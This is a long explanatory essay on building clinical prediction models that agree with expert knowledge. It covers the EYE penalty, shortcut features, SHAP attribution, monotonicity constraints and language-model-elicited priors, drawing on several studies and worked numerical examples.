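Wang and colleagues regard the infection result as a success because the model kept its accuracy, and an analyst could take the low AP as a sign that the data conflict with the experts' judgment. But in intensive care, the random marks produced no such sign. The researchers suspect this is because the marked and unmarked features are so collinear that even a random set predicts well, so the data support it.

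That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the main result. If 16 features chosen at random can reach an AP of 0.589, then an AP of 0.671 for the doctors' features is poor evidence that the doctors chose well. The higher score mostly shows that EYE uses whichever features someone marks, as long as the data permit it. An analyst who relied on a low AP to detect bad advice would have missed it here.

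Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they scored the retrained models against the shuffled list or the original one, and neither reading fits both tasks. Their explanation makes sense only for the shuffled list. Against the original list, 0.589 would be very surprising, since only about two of the 16 shuffled marks would land on features that the doctors had chosen. But the shuffled list doesn't fit the infection task, where 264 random features should score about 0.056 even if EYE didn't favor them, and 0.031 would rank them almost at the bottom. If the 0.031 refers to the original list, it is the same score every method got without those marks, so it isn't evidence that EYE resists bad advice.

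Shuffling the expert marks lowered EYE's AUC by 0.005 on the infection task and 0.023 on the intensive care task. The second loss isn't trivial, and it leaves EYE 0.031 below a lasso that uses no expert marks. This could be partly chance, since there were few test patients and the paper gives only one result for shuffled marks on each task.

Random marks, like the random gene names used to test LLM-Lasso, are also an unusually mild form of expert error. Real experts who err are more likely to pick something correlated with the true cause.

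### The wrong twin and the missing cause

Suppose the experts in the imaginary hospital mark the drip code but not antibiotics. If the two features are identical in the data, the proof from the previous section applies with the labels swapped, and EYE gives antibiotics a weight of exactly zero. The AUC doesn't change and the model agrees perfectly with the experts, so the mistake appears only when the hospital switches to tablets. A plain lasso might have chosen antibiotics.

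Experts can also overlook a cause. The unmarked features then include both real causes and shortcuts, which predict the outcome in the training data but not where the model is used. EYE can't tell the two apart because neither is marked. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* argues that ridge always reduces the weight on shortcuts compared with training without a penalty, but that lasso and EYE are not guaranteed to.

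An invented example shows how EYE can go wrong. Severity of illness is the sum of two uncorrelated causes, antibiotics (marked) and overcrowding on the ward (unmarked). A billing code has no effect of its own, but in the training data it happens to equal 0.6 times antibiotics plus 0.8 times overcrowding. All three features are standardised. Many sets of weights then predict severity perfectly, and when λ is tiny, training picks the one with the lowest penalty.

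| | Antibiotics | Overcrowding | Billing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EYE | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Ridge | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Lasso | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

Although the experts correctly marked antibiotics, EYE still gives the billing code some weight because the code can replace part of both causes at once. EYE relies on the code less than ridge does, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't make it the worst choice.

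Marks help more when the shortcut only duplicates what the experts know. In an appendix, Wang returned to the intensive-care data and treated the unmarked features that correlated strongly with known ones as shortcuts. Wang set these features to zero at test time, as if the hospital had stopped recording them. The EYE model did better than all its rivals when only the most strongly correlated features were zeroed. When more weakly correlated ones were zeroed too, only a model restricted to known features did better than EYE. This supports the idea that a credible model performs better when correlations break, which the original paper had only suggested. However, the test assumes that the experts are right, because it never zeroes the features they marked.

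*Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) applied EYE to the last layer of image models. One task was to identify a bird's species, with properties such as beak colour as the known features. The researchers added visual noise to the photographs so that the amount of noise gave a clue to the species. They tested the models with and without the noise.

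| Model | Accuracy with the clue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Known properties and image, with EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Known properties and image, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Image only | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Known properties only | 71.6% | 72.8% |

They chose the largest λ, and so the most agreement with domain knowledge, that didn't significantly reduce accuracy on validation data containing the clue. This agreement made no difference to accuracy until the clue disappeared, when it raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

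They also tested what happens when the expert knowledge is wrong. When they replaced some of the known properties with random numbers, EYE kept its advantage until none of the real properties were left. In a more realistic test, they trained the detectors for the known properties on photographs that contained the clue, which contaminated the supposedly trustworthy features. EYE still outperformed the standard models except at the strongest level of contamination. How wrong experts can be in this way before their advice does harm probably depends on the task.

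### When doctors and data disagree

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) studied real disagreements between clinicians and data. The researchers trained a rule-based model to predict deaths in intensive care from 17 variables. It produced 126 rules, each describing a type of patient, such as people over 80 with healthy kidneys. Fifteen clinicians who had not seen the death rates judged whether each type had a higher or lower risk than patients in general. The researchers then ranked the rules by the clinicians' judgement and by the actual death rate, and looked for the largest differences between the two rankings.

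The clinicians sometimes seem to have been wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients otherwise in fairly good condition. They also underestimated the danger of high levels of urea nitrogen or bilirubin in the blood, although medical research had already linked both to higher mortality.

In other cases the data were at fault. The clinicians expected patients with very low scores on a coma scale to be in great danger, but many of these patients survived. Staff couldn't test the responsiveness of patients on a breathing tube, and all of them were recorded with the lowest possible score. About 19% of the patients with tubes died, compared with 28% of the patients without tubes whose scores really were low.

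The clinicians also expected a high blood-oxygen ratio to be a good sign, but the model treated some high values as dangerous. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Nearly all of these patients had no breathing tube. Most patients with a value just above the average therefore had a tube, and the model was using the ratio as a proxy for having one. Among patients with a ratio above about 337, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

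Gennatas and colleagues then removed the rules that the clinicians disagreed with most and retrained the model. The AUC went down on held-out patients from the same dataset, but it went up on a later version of the database, which coded the same patients' variables differently, and on new patients from the following four years. Removing more rules helped until only the 53 with the closest agreement were left, when performance fell.

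An analyst who tested only on the original data would have concluded that listening to the clinicians made the model worse. The later data suggest that, on balance, it made the model better, even though the clinicians were wrong about some of the rules. (*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines a similar conflict in models of prostate cancer.)

### When agreement is free

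Requiring a model to agree with experts rules out some of the available models. With unlimited data from one hospital, the best remaining model predicts outcomes for that hospital's patients as accurately as the best model overall if one of the most accurate models already agrees with the experts. Otherwise, it is less accurate.

For two standardised features, the cost is easy to calculate. Let a be the correlation of the known feature with the outcome, b the correlation of the unmarked feature with the outcome, and ρ the correlation between the two features. Leaving out the unmarked feature reduces the share of variance explained by

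(b − ρa)² / (1 − ρ²)

The loss is zero when b = ρa, which means that the unmarked feature predicts the outcome only as well as its correlation with the known feature implies. Suppose antibiotics have a = 0.45 and a drip code has ρ = 0.9. If the drip code's correlation with severity is 0.405, a hospital loses nothing by ignoring it. At 0.42, the loss is about 0.1 percentage points, which few hospitals could detect. At 0.5, as in the earlier example, the loss is 4.75 points, and the drip code evidently contains information that antibiotics don't.

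When data is limited, agreement with domain knowledge can even improve accuracy, because it stops a model from fitting coincidences. In the dementia study, barring conditions that contradicted the neurologists did not reduce accuracy, but inverting the constraints did. Gennatas and colleagues found that a model restricted to rules the clinicians broadly agreed with needed half as much data to reach the highest accuracy.

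Wang writes that the work on EYE "debunks the notion that credibility comes at the cost of accuracy". That is fair for antibiotics and an almost identical drip code, and for the overlapping measurements in intensive care. It can't be true of asthma in the pneumonia records, where correcting the model necessarily makes its predictions slightly worse. That loss is worth accepting if the pattern comes from extra treatment, but not if the doctors have misjudged the risk, as the clinicians did with urea nitrogen. The AUC on the same records falls in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out how the hospital treated and recorded those patients.

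## Can credibility be required of models that are not linear?

Credibility can be only partly required of models that are not linear. Training can make boosted trees and neural networks follow what experts know, often with little or no loss of accuracy. But none of the methods enforces the whole definition of credibility, and checking whether they worked is harder than with a linear model because a feature in a non-linear model has no single weight.

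Suppose a model adds 3 points to the risk score for antibiotics only if the patient is over 65. The weight on antibiotics is then 3 for some patients and 0 for others, so it is unclear whether the model meets a rule that known features must have non-zero weights. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) similarly argue in *Right for the Right Reasons* that if experts give each feature a single mark, they assume it is equally relevant everywhere, but many features in a non-linear model matter only in certain cases.

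Some non-linear models are still readable. The GA2M that Caruana and colleagues trained on pneumonia patients has a curve for each feature, and a doctor can inspect the curve for asthma. Neural networks and boosted trees (hundreds of small decision trees whose outputs are added up) have no such curves, so researchers usually examine them with attribution methods, which give each feature a share of the credit for one prediction.

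### SHAP and the meaning of a missing feature

The best-known attribution method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals one patient's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Since the credit depends on the order in which features are revealed, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The credits add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average.

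With 23 features there are over 8 million sets of features to consider, so software often has to approximate. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several ways to do this. A more basic problem is deciding what the model would predict without the value of a feature, since most models need a value for every input.

Suppose half the patients in the imaginary hospital have both antibiotics and a drip, and the other half have neither. The drip model gives a score of 2 to patients with a drip and 0 to the rest, so the average score is 1. For a patient with both, SHAP has to divide the 1 point by which the score exceeds the average.

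The interventional version of SHAP fills in unrevealed features with values from random patients. Revealing antibiotics then doesn't change the expected score, because the drip model does not use them, and the drip code is credited with the full point. The conditional version uses the average score of patients who share the features revealed so far. Everyone on antibiotics has a drip, so revealing antibiotics first raises the expected score from 1 to 2, and revealing the drip code afterward adds nothing. In the opposite order, the drip code is credited with the full point, so averaging the two orders gives each feature half a point.

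| Model | Version of SHAP | Credit to antibiotics | Credit to drip code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics model | Interventional | 1 | 0 |
| Antibiotics model | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drip model | Interventional | 0 | 1 |
| Drip model | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An expert who used the conditional version would have to accept both models or reject both. The interventional version distinguishes them, but only by using their scores for patients who have a drip without antibiotics, and this hospital has no such patients. A linear model's weights determine those scores, but a neural network trained without such patients could give them almost any score.

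In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report which ones they made. Wang gives an example from a nutrition dataset, in which the conditional version gave age credit that belonged to other variables. This made age look protective in one comparison and highly risky in another. Wang's alternative, Shapley Flow, divides the credit along the arrows of a causal diagram. The user has to supply the diagram, so this method also depends on outside knowledge.

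Attribution methods can also disagree with each other. According to Sarpong and Commey, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. An average precision computed from such rankings could therefore depend as much on the choice of method as on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give similar explanations of them. That would make the score depend less on the choice of method, but the methods could still all show that the model uses the drip code.

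### Nine constraints on a prostate cancer model

Monotonicity constraints do not need attributions, because they restrict what the model can predict. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon and colleagues) tested them on records of 85,432 American men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the patients were.

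Without constraints, a neural network and a boosted-tree model both predicted that survival sometimes improves as the cancer's stage gets worse. The two models differed in where they predicted this, although they were trained on the same data.

The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if all else stayed the same. They kept the features for which a majority expected a consistent direction and discussed them with their main clinical collaborator. This left nine features, all of which should lower survival as they increase: age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look.

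They then trained boosted trees with XGBoost, a widely used program that can enforce such directions. A tree splits patients into groups by criteria such as whether their PSA is above 10. Koklev (2025) explains in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* that XGBoost enforces a constraint by restricting which splits a tree can use and limiting the values at the ends of its branches. It rejects any split that predicts better survival for the patients with higher PSA, and the limits stop later splits from undoing this.

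Vallon and colleagues used partial dependence plots to see what each model had learned. They set a feature to the same value for all the test patients, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for every possible value. The unconstrained model's plots for tumour stage, PSA and one of the cell grades went up and down, both where patients were scarce and where there were plenty, even though it had trained on 68,345 patients. The constrained model's plots only went down. Both models had an AUC of 0.77.

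The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random sets of each size. With 100 or 200 patients, the constrained model had a higher average AUC than the unconstrained one. With more patients, the two were about equal, but their predictions for individual patients still differed somewhat. When the researchers reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could only improve with age or stage, the model did significantly worse than the unconstrained one at every size. The data therefore supported the clinicians' directions overall, as Pazzani and colleagues had found with their dementia rules.

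Reversing all nine directions at once doesn't show that each one is right, because one mistaken direction among eight correct ones might hardly affect the AUC.

The constraints also don't prevent a model from satisfying a rule about a feature by ignoring that feature, as the drip model does. They don't specify where patients with missing values belong, and tumour stage was missing for 30% of the patients. The clinicians answered on the assumption that everything else stays the same, which may be hard to imagine because four of the nine features describe the stage of one cancer. If the tumour's stage goes up, the overall stage often does too.

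### When constraints reduce accuracy

Ben-David, Sterling and Tran (2009), in *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy*, had much less success. They compared eight classifiers on fifteen real-world datasets. Five of the classifiers were ordinal, designed for ordered categories such as poor, fair and good. The ordinal classifiers had no meaningful advantage over the others. Those that guaranteed monotonic predictions did not even have a meaningful advantage over a majority-based classifier, a crude baseline that predicts the most common category.

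This is a reason to be cautious about those algorithms more than about expert knowledge. Classifiers of that type usually require monotonicity in every feature, whereas Vallon and colleagues constrained only nine of the 23 features in their trees.

Koklev tested constraints on modern boosted trees using five datasets about loans and bankruptcies, constraining the direction of a feature's effect only where economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data made it clear. The constraints reduced the AUC by between roughly zero and 2.9%. (At an AUC of 0.80, a loss of 2.9% is about 0.023.) The loss was typically under 0.2% on large datasets and highest, at around 2 to 3%, on smaller datasets where many features had constraints.

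The result for small datasets does not necessarily contradict the prostate study, where constraints helped most when there were few patients. Koklev's smallest dataset had 700 borrowers for training, and by that size the advantage in the prostate study had already disappeared. Koklev also split each dataset only once, and the smallest test set contained 300 borrowers, so chance may explain part of the loss. In the prostate study, Vallon and colleagues averaged over 300 training sets and tested on 17,087 patients. Some of Koklev's constraints may also have been wrong. For example, a bank might assume that a higher value of some financial ratio always makes bankruptcy less likely, even though very high values are also a bad sign. The more features the bank constrains, the more likely it is to make such a mistake.

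### Marking the evidence case by case

A fixed list of known features makes little sense for text and images, because the top left pixel may show a beak in one photograph and a leaf in the next. Ross and colleagues therefore let experts mark the inputs that should not matter separately for each example, whereas the EYE penalty needs experts to identify the inputs that should matter.

Their method adds a penalty based on slopes. For each marked input, it measures how much the network's output would change if that input changed slightly, squares this slope, and adds up the squares. Training with this penalty reduces the influence of the marked inputs. The researchers chose not to reward large slopes on relevant inputs because nobody knows how large those slopes should be, and because they should be small wherever the network is confident.

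To test this, the researchers put a small grey square in a random corner of each picture in a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training pictures, the shade of the square revealed the digit. In the test pictures, it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on pictures without squares. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy on the test pictures returned to 96%.

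They also suggest a method for cases where nobody can say in advance what is irrelevant. After training one network, they mark the inputs it relied on most, train a second network that has to avoid them, and repeat the process. An expert can then choose among several accurate networks that work in different ways. With the digits, the second network already ignored the squares, though nobody had pointed them out.

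*Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adapted the 2018 idea of credibility to neural networks that classify text. Its method, CREX, uses rationales, the passages a person highlights as the reason for a label. In a set of film reviews averaging 794 words, people had highlighted about 125 words per review. CREX estimates how much each phrase or sentence contributes to the output by deleting it and measuring the change. It then penalises contributions from text outside the highlights and trains the network to become unsure when the highlighted text is missing.

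The next table compares ordinary training with CREX for three kinds of network. The divergence is the symmetric KL divergence between the contributions and the highlights, so lower is better. The last column shows accuracy on a separate collection of 50,000 film reviews.

| Network | Divergence, ordinary → CREX | Test accuracy, ordinary → CREX | Accuracy on other reviews, ordinary → CREX |
|---|---|---|---|
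| Convolutional | 2.86 → 2.24 | 93.7% → 93.8% | 74.3% → 78.4% |
| LSTM | 2.67 → 2.38 | 93.2% → 94.3% | 73.6% → 75.7% |
| Self-attention | 2.40 → 1.91 | 94.7% → 94.5% | 74.7% → 75.2% |

The last column is the most valuable. The divergence alone would be weak evidence, because CREX trains the network to score well on a closely related measure, and Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that people can manipulate attributions almost at will while hardly changing the predictions. Better accuracy on unfamiliar reviews suggests that the networks did come to rely on different words. But some of the gain may come from the extra information in the highlights. When Du and colleagues added the highlighted passages to the training data as extra reviews, without any penalty, the self-attention network reached 75.8% on the other reviews, slightly better than with CREX.

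The convolutional network did about as well with 500 highlighted reviews as with 1,500. It tolerated missing highlights but was much more sensitive to wrong ones. Accuracy on other reviews fell significantly when about 10% of the highlighting was mistaken.

### Known concepts, unknown concepts and shortcuts

Highlights can show where to look in an X-ray but not what to look for. Radiologists think in concepts such as bone spurs, which can appear in many different pixels. One solution is a concept bottleneck model, which first detects a list of known concepts and then predicts the outcome from those alone. This excludes all other information, including some that is useful. Wang and colleagues mention a model that used an unusually narrow windpipe, known as a sabre-sheath trachea, to recognise flare-ups of chronic lung disease. They say that most clinicians would leave this sign out if asked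 to list the relevant ones.

Concept credible models use the known concepts but also learn from the rest of the image. In the causal diagram of the problem, the outcome depends on known concepts C and unknown concepts U, both visible in the image. A shortcut S, such as the type of scanner, changes other parts of the image that are irrelevant to the diagnosis. S is correlated with the concepts in the training data, perhaps because patients who can't walk are X-rayed with a mobile scanner. That correlation may not hold where the model is used.

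The approach rests on two assumptions. The first is that the shortcut doesn't affect the known concepts, as when using a different scanner doesn't cause bone spurs. The second is that the shortcut adds no information about the outcome once the known concepts are given. For example, someone who already knows about a patient's bone spurs would learn nothing more about the severity of the arthritis from knowing which scanner was used. Nobody can test either assumption without knowing what the shortcut is.

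The residual version first predicts the outcome from the known concepts alone, then trains a second network on the image to predict the remaining error. Suppose severity of illness is the sum of antibiotics (known) and overcrowding (unknown), which are uncorrelated, and the drip code is an exact copy of antibiotics. The first stage gives antibiotics a weight of 1. The remaining error is due to overcrowding, which the drip code can't help predict, so the second stage gives the code no weight.

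This fails when the shortcut is correlated with an unknown concept. In the last section's example, a billing code equals 0.6 times antibiotics plus 0.8 times overcrowding, so it helps to predict the remaining error. If the second stage chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares, the code gets a weight of 0.40, which is better than ridge's 0.70 but worse than EYE's 0.33.

The EYE version trains one final layer on both sets of inputs. It applies the EYE penalty to that layer, treating the known concepts as the known features and everything the network extracts from the image as unmarked. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with unlimited data, both versions ignore a shortcut that is perfectly correlated with a known concept. For the residual version, the shortcut must also be independent of the unknown concepts. The billing code doesn't meet these conditions, so even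 EYE gives it some weight. The proof covers only linear models, so the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

The bird experiment from the last section, which used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, also tested the residual version. The residual version did about as well as the EYE version, with an accuracy of 75.6% when the visual noise gave a clue to the species and 76.0% when it didn't. The model restricted to known properties, a concept bottleneck model, resisted the shortcut but was less accurate than either version because it couldn't use the unknown concepts.

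The researchers had made the bird data satisfy both assumptions. They tied the amount of noise to the known concepts rather than directly to the species, so the noise added nothing beyond those concepts. Real shortcuts may well add something, as the grey squares did by helping the network get almost every training digit right. Wang and colleagues' rule for choosing λ could keep the model from giving up such a shortcut, because the rule allows no significant loss of accuracy on data that contain the shortcut. For this reason, Ross and colleagues warn against relying on validation accuracy and suggest increasing the penalty until it is about as large as the error term.

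Wang and colleagues also tried a harder case, detecting fluid in the lungs from about 107,500 chest X-rays. They removed some patients from the data so that being male had a correlation of 0.65 with having the condition, then tested the models on patients for whom this correlation ranged from 1 to −1. Every model got worse as the correlation moved towards −1. Sex provided information that the known concepts did not, which breaks the second assumption. The EYE version still did better than the other models throughout the range. According to the captions in Wang's dissertation, when the correlation in training was stronger, the concept bottleneck model did better than the EYE version on test patients who were very different from the training patients.

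The X-ray test also uses "known" loosely. The researchers trained a network to detect enlarged hearts, which often accompany fluid in the lungs, and used the 2,048 numbers in its last layer as the known concepts instead of asking radiologists to list any. The only domain knowledge was that the two conditions are related. Nobody can compare those numbers with a textbook, so a model built on them isn't interpretable and doesn't meet the 2018 definition of credibility. The bird model comes closer to meeting it because its known concepts have names, such as beak colour, but the part that learns unknown concepts is just as opaque. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not interpret that part and that experts would still need to check it for shortcuts.

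### Models that arrive already trained

All of these methods intervene in training, which may not be possible with tabular foundation models. Developers train these large models in advance on many real or artificial tables so that a hospital can apply them to its own records. Some, such as TabPFN, take the hospital's past cases as part of their input and predict outcomes for new ones without adjusting any weights, so the hospital has no training objective to add a penalty to. It can still choose which columns to provide, or check the reasons for the model's predictions afterwards.

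*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) proposes scoring such models on 25 criteria. One of them, "Feature Importance Clarity", covers whether a model identifies the features behind a prediction and whether those features are the ones clinicians would expect. For iron deficiency, these would be haemoglobin and ferritin, a protein that stores iron.

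The Feature Importance Clarity score does not yet measure whether the features a model relies on agree with domain knowledge. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues infer their scores from published descriptions of each model's design and leave direct measurement to future work. Every model starts with 10 points and loses one if it lacks explainability tools, so it can only score 9 or 10. A model with such tools would score 10 even if they showed that it diagnosed iron deficiency from a billing code.

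## Who decides what counts as well-established knowledge?

In practice, whoever builds a model decides what counts as well-established knowledge, by choosing whom to ask and what to ask them. Wang and colleagues admit that the definition of credibility is "a subjective matter", and their formula takes the list of known features as given. Two hospitals could apply the formula to the same model and disagree about whether it is credible because they had consulted different people.

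### Where the knowledge comes from

For the infection data, Wang and colleagues relied on specialists who drew on published research. They used an existing severity score for the intensive care data, so they didn't have to consult any clinicians there.

Moler-Zapata, Hutchings and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach for Combining Clinical Judgment with Machine Learning*, used a panel of six clinicians to help build a model of which patients with appendicitis do better without emergency surgery. They had English hospital records for 24,312 patients, each with at least two long-term illnesses. The clinicians, all with at least 25 years' experience, independently rated 28 illnesses as low, medium or high priority. The model had to include the nine illnesses with an average rating of medium or higher, and lasso chose among the rest.

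Established knowledge can also come from a written protocol. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols* (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) used two rules that earlier researchers had derived from public health guidelines on diabetes. The first predicts diabetes if a woman's body mass index (BMI) is at least 30 and her blood glucose is at least 126 mg/dL. The second predicts that she will stay healthy if her BMI is at most 25 and her glucose is at most 100. Neither rule applies to a woman with a BMI of 35 and a glucose level of 110.

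Even where the rules apply, they may misapply the guidelines. Doctors normally diagnose diabetes using a cut-off of 126 for blood taken after a fast. The dataset records glucose two hours after a sugary drink, for which the usual cut-off is 200. The lower cut-off may still help to predict who will develop diabetes within five years, which was the task here. But somebody has to match a guideline to the columns of a dataset, and that person can make a mistake even if the guideline is right.

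| Source | Who supplies the knowledge | What the researchers record | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research (infections) | Infectious-disease specialists | Yes or no for each feature | Direction, size and strength of evidence |
| Severity score (intensive care) | The score's developers | Yes or no for each feature | The points for each value, and later findings |
| Survey (prostate cancer) | Five clinicians | Direction of the effect, if most agree | Size, and minority views |
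| Panel (appendicitis) | Six clinicians | Three-level rating, averaged into yes or no | How divided the panel was |
| Ratings of patient groups (intensive care) | 15 clinicians | Five-point rating of each group's risk | The effect of any single feature |
| Protocol (diabetes) | The guidelines' authors | Cut-offs for two measurements | Patients outside the cut-offs |
| Language model | The authors of its training text | Expected weight and uncertainty for each feature | Where each number came from |

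The clinicians in these projects also answered different questions. In the prostate cancer survey, they judged what happens to survival if one feature increases and everything else stays the same. Gennatas and colleagues asked them how high the risk is for a certain group of patients. The appendicitis panel had to consider both whether an illness influences the choice of treatment and whether it changes how well the treatment works. An illness can make surgeons reluctant to operate without changing the benefit of operating, so a high rating could reflect either effect.

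Asking more detailed questions takes time. Gennatas and colleagues paid each clinician $100 to rate 126 groups, which took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per group. At that pace, each clinician would need about 26 hours to rate all 4,739 features in the infection data. SHELF, a formal procedure for turning expert judgement into probabilities, takes longer still. As *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) describes it, the experts receive training, make individual judgements, discuss them as a group and reach a consensus. The organisers then fit a probability distribution to that consensus.

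Wang suggests automatically searching medical journals for possible risk factors, then having experts correct the list. Experts might also find it easier to name a related task than to mark features, as in the X-ray experiment that used enlarged hearts to help detect fluid in the lungs. Wang did not compare these sources, so there is little evidence about which gives the most reliable list for the effort.

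### Asking a language model

Since 2024, several groups have asked language models instead of people. In *AutoElicit* (2024), a language model plays the role of an expert and gives each feature an expected weight and a standard deviation. These form a prior, a description of which weights are likely before anyone sees the data. The method asks the question in many wordings and combines the answers. It improved predictions when there were few labelled examples, including on private data about urinary tract infections.

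Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, ran a harder test, comparing language-model priors with the best of several standard methods that shrink weights towards zero. With 20 training cases per problem, the priors reduced the prediction error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six of 18 problems and increased it by 8.8% to 57% on four. On the other eight, the difference was small. Two of the four failures were artificial datasets whose descriptions didn't match how the numbers had been generated, so a human expert would presumably have failed there too.

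Memorization alone doesn't explain the successes. Zou and Liu also used New York house sales from May and June 2026, which could not have been in the language model's training data. The model's prior reduced the error by 5.8% when there were 20 sales to learn from, but the advantage had disappeared by 100 sales. In three further problems, the correct weights followed from formulas that were not in the prompt. The model gave every relevant feature the right sign and every irrelevant one a weight of zero, but the sizes of the nonzero weights were wrong.

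That would make language models better suited to marking features and giving the direction of effects than to supplying numbers. Their stated uncertainty is less reliable than their estimates of effect size. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time, but no model's intervals contained it more than 44% of the time. The intervals typically needed to be two to five times as wide to reach 95%. Larger models gave better answers, while extra reasoning had inconsistent effects. Zou and Liu ran most of their tests on one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so stronger models may do better than their results suggest.

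Asking the same question many times doesn't help much. Zou and Liu found that the errors in different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from the same prompt, from reworded prompts or from two companies' models. If all the answers have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging K of them multiplies the squared error by roughly

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

If the errors in a language model's answers have a correlation of ρ = 0.95, the average of 20 answers has 0.9525 times the variance of a single answer, so the typical error falls by about 2%. Averaging the answers of 20 experts with independent errors would reduce it by 78%. Real experts have read many of the same textbooks, so the reduction for them would fall somewhere in between. A hospital that asked a language model 20 times about a risk factor and got the same answer every time would have little more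 evidence than after the first answer.

The feature names also matter a lot. When Zou and Liu removed them, the models mostly gave expected weights of zero. When they kept the names but shuffled the descriptions, the answers stayed nearly the same on 17 of 28 problems. A language model might therefore judge a billing code by its name, even if the description showed that this hospital used it for something else.

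Outside knowledge could be most useful when a model moves to a new population. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* tested this by training on one group, such as heart patients recruited in one place, and predicting for another. Language-model priors helped on four of five datasets, reducing the squared error by up to 7.9%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers assigned the expected weights to the wrong features or flipped their signs at random, so it depended on the content of the priors. But on three datasets the priors helped just as much with cases like those in the training data, which means they improved the model generally. Only one dataset gave clear evidence of better transfer. In the yes-or-no tasks, the priors improved the predicted probabilities but not the ranking, so anyone who measured only AUC would have missed the gain.

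It is reasonable to have a language model draft the list for experts to correct, but the model is a poor final authority, partly because its errors may match those in the data. Zou and Liu warn that training text can contain the same historical discrimination as the records. If it does, the prior and the data will agree, and comparing them will not reveal the discrimination.

### A risk factor on its own and in a model

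Studies often establish a risk factor by examining it alone or adjusting for a few other variables, such as age. A weight in a linear model, like the −0.26 on antibiotic days, depends on the model's other features. The weight can therefore differ from a study's finding even if the study and the model are both correct.

Antibiotics raise the risk of *C. difficile* infection largely by killing protective gut bacteria. If a model included a direct measurement of those bacteria, the correct weight for antibiotics might be near zero, even though textbooks list them as a risk factor.

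A feature can also be useful in a model without being a risk factor. Suppose that patients who live far from the hospital stay longer because it is harder to arrange their journey home. Suppose also that length of stay has a correlation of 0.5 with both severity of illness and distance, and that distance has no correlation with severity. The best weights for predicting severity are then 0.67 for length of stay and −0.33 for distance (all variables standardised). Among patients with equally long stays, those from far away tend to be less ill, because distance explains part of their stay. Adding distance to the model raises the share of variance in severity explained from 25% to 33%, yet studies of distance alone would not have led anyone to list it as a known feature.

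Zou and Liu found that language models tend to describe each feature's effect alone, even though the task is to predict its weight alongside the others. In data on Californian house prices, this accounted for 97% of the squared gap between the expected and actual weights. Neither rewording the question nor converting the answers mathematically solved the problem. However, the answers were quite good descriptions of single features. On three of four benchmarks, they worked nearly as well as the true one-feature effects calculated from all the data.

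Human experts may well do the same, since most of what they have read describes risk factors this way. Gennatas and colleagues' question avoids the difficulty at first, because anyone can count how many patients in a group died and compare the result with the clinicians' ratings. But the difficulty returns when the researchers use the ratings to choose which rules to keep, because a rule's weight in the final model depends on the other rules.

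### Experts who disagree, and how sure they are

The intraclass correlation between the six clinicians on the appendicitis panel was 0.62, which Moler-Zapata and colleagues describe as fair to good. This measure is 1 if the clinicians give identical ratings and near 0 if two ratings of the same illness are no more alike than ratings of different illnesses. If 0.62 is the reliability of one clinician's ratings, the average of all six has a reliability of about 0.91, and a similar panel would probably choose much the same illnesses. If 0.62 is the reliability of the average, a single clinician's ratings have a reliability of only about 0.21, so a hospital that asked one doctor would get a rather arbitrary list.

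This is only a rough guide to agreement on risk factors, because the panel rated how relevant illnesses were to a choice of treatment. All six clinicians were also co-authors who had discussed the survey's purpose beforehand, so outsiders might have agreed less.

Averaging the clinicians' ratings hides their remaining disagreement. An illness that three clinicians rate high and three rate low gets the same average as one that all six rate medium, so both enter the model and get the same mark in a yes-or-no list.

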